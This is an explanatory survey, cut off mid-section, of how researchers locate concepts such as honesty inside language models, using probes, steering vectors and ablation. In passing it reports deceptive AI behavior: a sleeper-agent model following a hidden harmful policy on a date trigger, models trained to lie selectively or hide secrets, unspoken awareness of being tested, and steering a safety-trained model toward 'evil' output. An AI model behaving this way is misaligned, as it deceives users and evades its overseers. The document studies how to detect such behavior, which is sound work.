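# Behavioral and representational definitions of a concept inside a language model

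## What it means to locate a concept in a model

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Researchers often write that a model "has a concept" of honesty, harm or fairness, and support this with a measurement. Some look for the concept in the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, while others look for it in the answer itself. The two methods may not measure the same thing, which matters to anyone who wants to use them to check a model's values.

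Suppose four researchers want to know whether a model has a concept of honesty. The first runs honest and dishonest statements through the model and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. The probe sorts the statements almost without error. The second uses the same activations to compute a steering vector, which makes the model's answers more candid when it is added back in during writing. The third puts "be honest" in the prompt and records how the probabilities of the answers change. The fourth computes the gradient of an honesty score to find which small changes to the vectors for the input words would raise the score most. Each could report having found the model's concept of honesty, but the probe might have picked up the formal tone of the honest statements, the steering vector might produce bluntness, and the prompt might bring out whatever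 people usually write after the word "honest".

Here, a concept is the property a researcher wants to locate. Researchers usually specify it with contrasting examples, some that have the property and some that lack it.

### Activations, directions and scores

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its input embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network transforms the vector at each position. Each layer reads from a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, often several thousand numbers long. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*,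 use the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The prediction "Louisiana" depends only on the final vector at the word "in", so everything relevant about the earlier words must have reached that vector.

At the end the model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations. To score an activation $h$ along a direction $v$, researchers take the dot product $h \cdot v$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. This score is the projection. (Some authors first scale $v$ to length 1, which changes the units and not the ranking.) The most common way to get a direction from contrast examples is the mean difference,

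$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{x \in X_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{x \in X_-} h(x),$$

where $X_+$ holds the $n_+$ examples with the concept and $X_-$ the $n_-$ examples without it. In a toy model with two-number activations, let the honest statements average $(4, 2)$ and the dishonest ones $(1, 2)$. Then $v = (3, 0)$, and a new activation of $(2, 7)$ gets a score of 6. Anything else that differs on average between the two sets also ends up in $v$. If the honest statements are longer, $v$ is partly a direction for length.

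Researchers often grade such a score by its AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. If three honest statements score 12, 9 and 5 and three dishonest ones score 6, 3 and 2, then eight of the nine honest-dishonest pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Comparing two directions calls for the cosine, the dot product divided by both lengths:

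$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, but it depends on the coordinates used for the activations. At the last step, the model computes its logits as dot products between the final activation and one vector per token. If we triple the first number in every final activation and divide the matching number in every token's vector by three, the outputs don't change. But the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which had a cosine of 0, become $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.8. So a cosine is meaningful only once we have chosen how to measure angles. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* proposes choosing a measure that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently of each other, such as a speaker's sex and the language of the output. Such concepts generally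 aren't perpendicular under the ordinary Euclidean measure.

### Two kinds of definition

A concept can be defined representationally, as whatever inside the model carries the information about it, or behaviorally, as whatever produces the matching change in the model's output.

AI safety researchers draw a related distinction between behavioral and mechanistic definitions. The standard example is the induction head, where a head is one of the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. Behaviorally, an induction head is any head that, on repeated random sequences, looks back to where the current token occurred before and raises the logit of the token that came next. Mechanistically, it is a head that does this copying in a particular way, by working together with a head in an earlier layer. The two definitions pick out overlapping but different sets of heads. Heads that meet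 the behavioral definition often do other work too, even in very small models, and a researcher who treats the definitions as equivalent will overestimate how well the model's internals are understood.

Behavioral definitions are easier to check than mechanistic ones, and they can be correct even when people misunderstand the mechanism. People could correctly identify fire as the hot orange stuff that cooks food while wrongly believing that it was the release of a substance called phlogiston. But a correct mechanistic definition supports predictions about new inputs and about what will happen when someone removes a part. A representational definition is less demanding than a mechanistic one, because it only requires the information to be present somewhere in the model. It leaves open how the model computed the information and whether any later layer uses it, and most problems with probes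 arise from these two unknowns.

### The same dispute about belief

Philosophers of mind have had this argument about belief. Representationalists hold that a person believes something when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in their thinking. Dispositionalists hold that believing something is being disposed to act and react in the characteristic ways, whatever the internal arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives an example that favors the dispositional side. Rudolfo, an alien, arrives on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what is in his head.

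A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it is a problem for the behavioral definition of belief, because the person holds the belief without showing the usual behavior. A belief also doesn't determine behavior by itself, since a person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Both problems apply to language models. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, accurate beliefs would help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to tell the truth, but their outputs would look quite different.

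The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional view of belief in which the relevant dispositions include conscious experience and patterns of inference as well as behavior. For machines whose consciousness is in doubt, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* proposes belief\*, which leaves out conscious experience. A language model has a belief\* that P if it consistently outputs P when asked, brings up P when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies P, draws the obvious consequences, and remains stable in all these respects until new evidence arrives. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese. The model answered iron, but in the same reply listed cobalt in that position. By this standard it had no settled belief\* about the answer, whatever a probe might show. *Dispositionalism,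 Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* adds that representationalism "overcommits on cognitive architecture".

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend the opposite for language models. The usual ways of eliciting human beliefs, such as offering bets, do not work on a system that cannot collect winnings, but researchers can read and edit every number inside the model, which nobody can do with a brain. This argument from access still holds, though another part of their case is out of date. In 2024 they could write that models did no long-term planning. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, which gives researchers much more behavior to study.

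Functionalism falls between the behavioral and representational views. On this view, a state counts as a belief because of what causes it and what it causes.

### What a representation has to do

Philosophers' criteria for neural networks are two-sided in the same way. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits the model at one activation $h$, which the layers below produce and the layers above use. The activations represent a property $Z$ if they carry information about $Z$, the model uses that information to perform its task, and they could in principle misrepresent $Z$.

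Information here has its technical sense, the drop in uncertainty about $Z$ once $h$ is known:

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

with $H$ standing for entropy. A probe's average loss (cross-entropy, the usual penalty for poor predictions) puts a ceiling on the second term, so a probe that predicts well on new examples shows that the information is there. This is how probing connects to an old idea about representation, on which, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recounts, smoke carries information about fire and thermometers about temperature. The guarantee has limits. A probe's score depends on the choice of classifier and of examples as well as on the model, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes explicit.

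Showing that a model uses the information in an activation requires an experiment. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of subject–verb agreement. A probe may read from an activation whether the subject is singular or plural, but this alone is only a correlation. The researcher then removes the number information, leaves everything else in place, and checks whether the verbs stop agreeing. Harding explains why this is difficult. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so the edit has to defeat every plausible probe, not only the one the researcher trained. The edit must also preserve the information that the same activation carries about many other properties.

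The requirement that a representation can be wrong comes from a puzzle about frogs. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, then it stands for "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Philosophers usually answer that the state stands for what its function is to track, where evolution, or training in a model's case, determines the function. Millière and Buckner describe a test based on this standard. When the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, researchers check whether the probe also reads "plural". If it does, they push the activation toward "singular". If the model then writes the correct verb, the wrong internal value probably caused the mistake.

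Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the error requirement and instead requires the information to support robust behavior, meaning behavior that survives small changes in the circumstances. In his example, two drivers have a map of Toronto. One lines up the compass rose backwards and reliably fails to arrive, while the other reliably succeeds. Success therefore depends on the procedure that uses the representation as well as on the representation. The map also carries information about which ink the printing factory had in stock, which a probe could read, but it does not represent the ink, because none of the drivers' behavior depends on that information.

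For truth in particular, Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements, each a matter of degree. The readings should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to have learned. They should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite values and paraphrases get the same value. They should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for both cities and arithmetic. The model should also use them. Accuracy alone is weak evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier shown that truth probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences.

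These accounts fit a concept like grammatical number better than they fit a value. Yetman restricts his account to states that track how things are, and sets aside states that aim at how things should be. "A concept of honesty" could mean either kind of state. An auditor who finds that a model can recognize a lie in a text still knows little about whether the model is inclined to lie.

### Where the four methods measure

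| Method | Where the researcher acts | Where the evidence comes from | Observes or intervenes | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Nowhere | Activations | Observes | Representational |
| Steering vector | Activations | Output | Intervenes | Mixed |
| Word or instruction in the prompt | Input text | Output | Intervenes on the input only | Behavioral |
| Gradient to the input embeddings | Nowhere, unless the researcher goes on to train a new input vector | Input embeddings | Observes; training a new vector makes it an intervention | Depends on the score |

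Whether a gradient uses a representational or behavioral definition of a concept depends on which score the researcher differentiates. The gradient of a probe's score uses the probe's definition, while the gradient of an output probability uses a behavioral one.

Steering draws on both definitions. Researchers typically find the vector in activations, often as the mean difference $v$ given above, without using the model's later output. They then replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ during generation, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and judge the vector by the resulting text. The same $v$ can serve as a probe, through the projection $h \cdot v$, and as a steering vector, through addition, but the arithmetic doesn't ensure that a vector good for one purpose is good for the other. *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* makes the same observation about three notions in the literature: parallel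 differences between word pairs such as king and queen, directions that a classifier can read, and vectors that steer. The talk reports a proof that the three coincide under a suitable choice of inner product (the rule that fixes lengths and angles), where a concept is a factor that someone can vary in isolation to affect the output.

Successful steering also doesn't meet the use criterion, even though both involve editing activations. Harding's test measures whether the model's performance drops when information is removed, whereas steering tests whether the text changes when $v$ is added, often in larger amounts than the model would ever produce on its own. A change in the text shows that the later layers respond to $v$, but not that they rely on it when the activations are left unedited.

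## The concept as what a probe can read from activations

The strongest argument for the representational definition is that a model can't act on a distinction its activations don't encode. If two inputs produce the same activations at some layer, at every token position, then every later layer computes the same thing for both and the outputs get the same probabilities. So a model that lies to one kind of user and not to another must encode some difference between the two. A model may also encode a distinction that never shows in its text, and auditors have most reason to worry about those cases.

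Probes can sometimes detect concepts that a model's output doesn't reveal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recounts several studies in which linear probes recovered whether a statement was true while the model was outputting something false. The experiments in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used copies of a model, each further trained to keep one of five concepts secret. A probe trained under one prompting condition still identified the secret under others, including one where the copies produced the same text. However, each secret had its own copy, so the probe may partly have been detecting differences between the copies rather than the secrets themselves. Probes can also be more accurate than methods that use only outputs. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes for made-up answers were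 at least 80% accurate on every natural-language benchmark, while methods that sample the model's answers mostly stayed near chance.

In an older case, a "sleeper agent" model behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden harmful policy when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector in 2024 that caught the harmful mode, even though they fitted it on examples that contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behavior (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

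Other hidden states have been much harder to find with probes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares how well ten probes predict a marker of a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. One ready-made direction scored 0.931 on one benchmark and below chance on another.

### Training and testing a probe

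Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, applied the usual procedure to deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they presented 306 true facts as the assistant's replies, with the last five words cut off. Each truncated reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", appears twice, once under a system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) that calls the assistant honest and once under one that calls it deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio collected activations only from the reply, because a probe with access to the system prompt could simply detect the word "deceptive". Since the probed words are identical, any difference in their activations comes from the system prompt's effect on how the model processes them.

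A model produces one activation per token at each layer, so the researcher has to choose which ones to probe. Bajwa and Poesio tried all 32 layers with cross-validation, which trains on part of the training data, tests on the rest, and rotates the parts. For each concept they kept the earliest layer with the highest AUROC, which was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. The best token position depended on the data. For sycophancy, the last token worked best. The sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed only near the end, where, for example, one placed Bishkek in Germany and the other in Kyrgyzstan. For high stakes, where the evidence is spread over a whole conversation, probes that used every token did better.

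The standard classifier is logistic regression. It has a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and turns an activation $h$ into a probability that the concept is present:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p(h_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. The last term penalizes large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training set.

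The researcher then tests the probe on examples it hasn't seen, and its score depends heavily on how much these differ from the training examples. On held-out examples of the same kind, the token-averaged logistic regression of Bajwa and Poesio had an AUROC of 1.000 for deception and 0.993 for high stakes. The AUROC fell to 0.706 on role-playing examples, where the reply itself was honest or deceptive, and to 0.774 on real conversations with high or low stakes. Model size may explain part of the drop, since an earlier deception probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.964 on the same role-playing set. Still, an auditor who saw only the first two scores would have learned very little about how the probes would perform in use. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) points out that training data for probes are almost always synthetic.

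### What the weight vector optimizes

The loss $L$ measures how well $w$ separates the two classes, not how well it describes the difference between them. Suppose honest statements have activations $(1 + n, n)$ and dishonest ones $(-1 + n, n)$, where $n$ is an irrelevant quantity, such as topic, that varies between $-5$ and $5$ in the same way for both. The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, which correctly shows that honesty affects only the first number. But it classifies poorly, because an honest statement with $n = -3$ scores lower than a dishonest one with $n = 3$. The direction $(1, -1)$ subtracts the topic out and separates the classes perfectly, and a lightly penalized logistic regression will approach it. The $-1$ in that direction only cancels $n$, since the second number is unrelated to honesty.

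The two directions also weight the examples differently. Setting the derivative of $L$ with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i \big(y_i - p(h_i)\big)\, h_i .$$

Each example influences the probe in proportion to the error the probe still makes on it. Clear cases of honesty therefore have almost no influence, and most of it comes from borderline cases, whereas a mean difference weights every example in a class equally.

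All of this is fine in a classifier, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat the probe's output as the strength of the concept in the model, a common step that *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes. For the same reasons, the angle between two probes can be misleading. In simulations in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the ordinary cosine between two probes poorly predicted whether one would work on the other's data, while a cosine adjusted for how the activations vary predicted this almost perfectly.

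### Whether the probe learns the task itself

An early worry was that a probe with enough capacity could learn the concept from its own training labels, using the activations only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test for this. The researcher assigns random labels, trains the same kind of probe on them, and reports how far the score on the real labels exceeds the score on the random ones. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that probes can do well on random labels, in which case a high score reflects the probe's ability to memorize.

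The usual replies are to keep the probe linear and small. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did both. They trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on pairs of short texts, which a language model wrote to match in structure and differ in the concept. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, their ambition probe was about 91% accurate with 4,096 weights and at least 75% accurate with 40. When they randomized the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. This drop doesn't show that the probe was unable to memorize its training data, because they kept the true labels in the test set, where any probe trained on random labels would score about 50% however much it could memorize.

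A more troubling result from the same experiments is that averaging the input embeddings, before the model had done any computation, gave 87% accuracy. Most of the information the probe needed was in the choice of words. The model's own processing mattered more on longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran the probes word by word through 32-sentence stories in which the concept appeared in only two sentences. Readings from the current word rose in those sentences and fell afterwards, while readings from a running average lost the pattern.

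### Correlates of the concept

Today the more serious objection is that the probe reads something that goes along with the concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why AUROC can't rule this out. Let $T$ be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, let $N$ be an unrelated attribute that is also 0 or 1, and compare the scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Under both scores, every example with the concept gets at least 1 and every example without it gets less than 1, so AUROC is perfect. But $s_2$ changes when only $N$ changes.

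Klein measured how much this happens. In one test on restaurant reviews, the concept was the reviewer's opinion of the service, and the attribute to ignore was their opinion of the food. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the training data. Klein then took reviews that people had rewritten to reverse only the opinion of the food, and measured how far the "service" score moved as a share of the gap between good and bad service. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B whose AUROC was statistically tied with the best, the shift ranged from 54% to 83% of the gap. For probes that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', changing the subject's gender moved the score by 9% to 42%. The correlation between a probe's AUROC and this sensitivity was positive in some settings and negative in others, so AUROC did not reliably predict how sensitive a probe would be.

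One remedy is to break the correlation in the training data. When the concept and the attribute agreed only half the time, the net shift fell to within 8% of the gap for the biographies and for product reviews, though some probes for restaurant service still moved by up to 28%. Removing the attribute's direction before training also helped and barely lowered AUROC. But both remedies require the researcher to name the attribute and label it. This is easy for service and food, but for honesty the list of attributes might include formality, confidence, length and politeness, and nobody knows when it is complete. Methods that use no labels don't avoid the problem either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), most of them found the most salient feature in the data instead of the one specified in the prompt.

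### The prompt behind the direction

The wording of a prompt can also be a correlate, and it is hard to notice because the researcher supplies it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined attempts to measure whether models recognize that they are being tested. Researchers usually take the mean difference in activations between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that look like ordinary use, then report how well this direction separates new examples. Noël wrote six wordings for each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same task texts in every pair.

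Directions computed from the same pair of wordings on different halves of the texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The wording also changed the correlation between model size and apparent test awareness. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another, although the two pairs differed only in how they described ordinary use. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this correlation, and Noël reproduced both signs by changing the wording.

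Noël then split the variance of the score among its sources and found that differences between models accounted for 0.8% of it. Adding test items would barely help, because most of the unreliability came from different wordings ranking the models differently. Averaging over about nine wordings might be enough if models differ as much as published scores suggest. These figures come from four models in one family, and two other families showed the same pattern with different magnitudes. The test set was also flawed, because a classifier that only counted words could tell its two classes apart with an AUROC of 0.993.

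Using trained probes instead of the mean differences Noël worked with doesn't seem to fix this. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites a study by Natarajan and colleagues of about 2,000 trained deception probes, in which the choice of prompts for fitting accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on a fixed test set.

### Truth probes fitted only where the model is honest

Jayabahu's own experiments concern a probe that appears to show a model has lost track of the truth. In a game, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial.

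Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. On those trials the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. The labels for a "truth probe" and for a "required answer probe" are identical, so training produces one probe that fits both names. With rivals the two labels are opposites, and therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 .$$

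A score near zero as a truth probe is the same finding as a score near one as a probe for the required answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on allies was almost perfectly inverted on rival trials, with an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, averaged over three training runs. The model had not hidden or erased the truth, because a probe fitted on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The inversion did not occur in two other models that gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. Their probes fitted on allies had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

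The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the gain. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe could be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which makes copying unlikely. However, none of three attempts at reward training produced a model that lied selectively about an inferred bit. Mixed fitting is also hard to use in practice because it requires labeled examples of the model lying, and an auditor who had those would already know much of what the probe was meant to reveal.

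A related experiment shows that fitting a new probe for every condition can be misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 instructions to deceive rivals. A single probe, fitted once and kept fixed, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials. Probes refitted on honest trials under each instruction ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the low scores could be mistaken for evidence that some instructions had inverted the model's representation of truth. Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, though both had been perfectly accurate on held-out honest trials.

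### A thousand concepts at once

Most of these experiments involve a handful of concepts. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts that bear on AI safety, including honesty, sycophancy and several moral values. They used mean differences, which had detected concepts better than sparse autoencoder features (directions that a network finds without labels) on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. For each concept, they wrote a sentence or two contrasting it with an opposite, and two language models turned this into matched pairs of stories in five languages and ten genres. The roughly two million stories cost about $500 in total.

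Detection within this material was nearly perfect. When one language was left out of the fitting data, the median AUROC on that language was at least 0.997 in each of three models, and when one of the two story-writing models was left out, it was at least 0.993. The directions were also stable across five prompt formats, with average cosines between about 0.90 and 0.98. This is compatible with Noël's results because Scherbakov and colleagues put the same format around both stories in a pair, so most of its effect cancels in the subtraction, while Noël's experiments contrasted the wordings themselves.

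Directions needed far fewer stories to reach a high AUROC than to become reproducible. With eight stories on each side, the median AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions computed from different sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. This can happen because many directions can separate the same two classes. With 1,000 stories per side, the directions were reproducible. Directions stabilized more slowly when the two sides used similar words. The slowest 5% in every model included truthfulness versus lying, altruism versus egoism, and loyalty versus betrayal, which are the sort of concepts an audit of values would begin with.

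There is less evidence from natural text. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages by each direction, and a judge model checked the highest-scoring ones. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in every model, and about 99% had 16 or more. The top-ranked text therefore often contains the concept, but this test doesn't measure how many examples the direction missed, which someone building a monitor would need to know.

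### What a probe score supports

A low probe score is weak evidence that information is absent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.814 for one linear probe and 0.944 for another, and attributes the gap to training settings meant for much larger probes. Information can also be missing at one layer and clear at the next, or present in a form that no linear probe can read.

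A high score on suitably varied data supports the more definite claim that, at this layer and position and for inputs like these, the information is linearly available, meaning that a dot product is enough to recover it. Later layers also begin by taking dot products with the residual stream, so they could use the information in this form, but a probe score can't show that they do. In Jayabahu's game, adding the direction with the perfect AUROC back into the lying Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

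## The concept as what a steering vector makes the model do

Under an interventional definition, a vector counts as a model's concept only if adding it makes the concept appear in the output. By this definition, the direction that failed to make Jayabahu's lying model truthful was not the model's concept of truth.

An advantage of this definition is that the model's own layers decode the vector. A probe can use anything that separates the examples, whereas a steering vector has to work through the model's unmodified later layers. Most arbitrary changes to an activation would have no interesting effect or would produce gibberish. So if one vector makes the replies to many unrelated questions more empathetic and they remain fluent, the later layers must already convert something like that vector into empathy. The printing ink in Yetman's map example would fail this test.

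Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answer questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. They subtracted the average role activation from the average activation of the models' ordinary replies to get an axis. Pushing a model slightly away from the ordinary end of this axis made it more likely to take on another identity completely instead of continuing to describe itself as an AI. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in Billa (2026), *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, there are 171 of these concepts, and their directions causally affect behavior.

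### From a trait description to a vector

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, an automated way to get a steering vector from a short description of a character trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built an empathy vector for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first four steps below follow their version, and the last two are the usual way to steer with the vector.

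1. A helper model turns the trait into five pairs of opposed system prompts. In one pair, the positive prompt asks for compassion and genuine care, and the negative prompt asks for detachment and dismisses the person's feelings as irrelevant.
2. The helper model also writes 40 questions that leave room for the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job. The target model answers every question under all ten prompts, which gives 400 responses.
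3. A judge model rates each response for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers keep responses to positive prompts that score above 50 and responses to negative prompts that score below 50.
4. For each response they keep, they average the activations at a given layer over all its tokens. The persona vector $v$ is the mean difference between the two groups.
5. To steer, researchers add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at one layer throughout generation, and try several strengths $\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait.
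6. A judge rates the steered responses for the trait, and preferably for coherence as well.

The filter in step 3 makes the vector depend partly on behavior, because a response has to show the trait as well as come after a prompt that asks for it. Some versions are stricter, such as *Persona Matters* (2026), which also requires a coherence score of at least 50. But the filter can remove too many responses. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) generates 2,400 responses per trait and uses the unfiltered set if fewer than five remain on either side. This happened only for "evil", so that vector mostly contrasts being told to be evil with being told not to be, regardless of what the model wrote.

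### Reading the trait score

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran the procedure on 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, with steering strengths from 0 to 2.5. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and steering added at most 10 points, and steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10. They found 28 steerable traits in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Steering raised scores most for traits like hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

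Most of the other traits were natural, which makes it hard to locate a model's values this way. Empathy and trustworthiness in a clinical setting were natural in both models, as was ethical behavior as an agent. When a model already shows a trait almost all the time, adding the vector can't raise the score much, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the vector is the concept. Subtracting the vector might provide more, but Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative strengths.

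Zeng and colleagues did have one striking success, with "evil". The safety-trained gpt-oss-20b refused to produce positive examples, so they computed the vector in a public variant fine-tuned to be amoral. When they added it to the original model, the average evil score reached 62. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44, and in some replies the model's written reasoning turned back toward its safety policy. The vector thus had much the same effect in a closely related model as in the one it came from. However, they ran no controls with random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the effect came from disturbing the model at all.

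The success of steering also depends on the strength $\alpha$. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge marked a response as a success only if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because weak steering left the concept out and strong steering kept the model from answering coherently. Overall success was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates appear to pool all strengths, so a well-chosen strength should do better. The range of strengths that worked was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to steer than asking a clarifying question or taking on a persona.

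The strength of steering can even change which concept seems to be present. Lu and colleagues found that steering models away from their usual persona produced ordinary role-play at lower strengths and often produced a mystical, theatrical style of writing at higher strengths. A definition of a concept by what its vector does must therefore specify how much of the vector to add.

### Adding a direction and removing it

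Adding a vector tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behavior. To test whether it is necessary, researchers remove the direction from the activations of a model that already shows the behavior. With $\hat v$ for $v$ scaled to length 1, the edit is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v,$$

which sets the projection on $v$ to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, both edits can create activations that the model would never produce by itself, and an added vector may bypass the computation that normally creates the feature.

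A direction sometimes passes both tests. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a direction that could induce a model to derail was also largely necessary for derailing. Removing it cut the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses, but 19 and 23 responses still derailed.

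In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) distinguished three modes of sycophancy, in which the model agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. For each mode, they found the eight main directions in which the model's activations differed from neutral ones. Adding the mode's average shift along these directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the behavioral change for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. They conclude that the model stores the information redundantly. Their removal test was fairly weak, though, because they edited only the last token's activation, and later layers could still get the same information from earlier tokens.

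Redundancy also makes removal hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example. Suppose an activation holds the same fact $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. If the later layers read the second copy, the model's behavior doesn't change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the fact. If they read the first, performance collapses even though the activation still contains the fact.

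Jiang tested this in small models on formal tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by under 3%. Harding's requirement that an edit defeat every plausible probe therefore matters in practice. No comparable test exists for the personality traits above, and until someone runs one, a failed removal shows only that the model can do without that direction.

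### When steering backfires

A steering vector's average effect can hide many failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's personality, ethics and politics. Each question has one answer, $y^+$, that matches the behavior and another, $y^-$, that doesn't. They measured how much steering changed the difference $\text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$.

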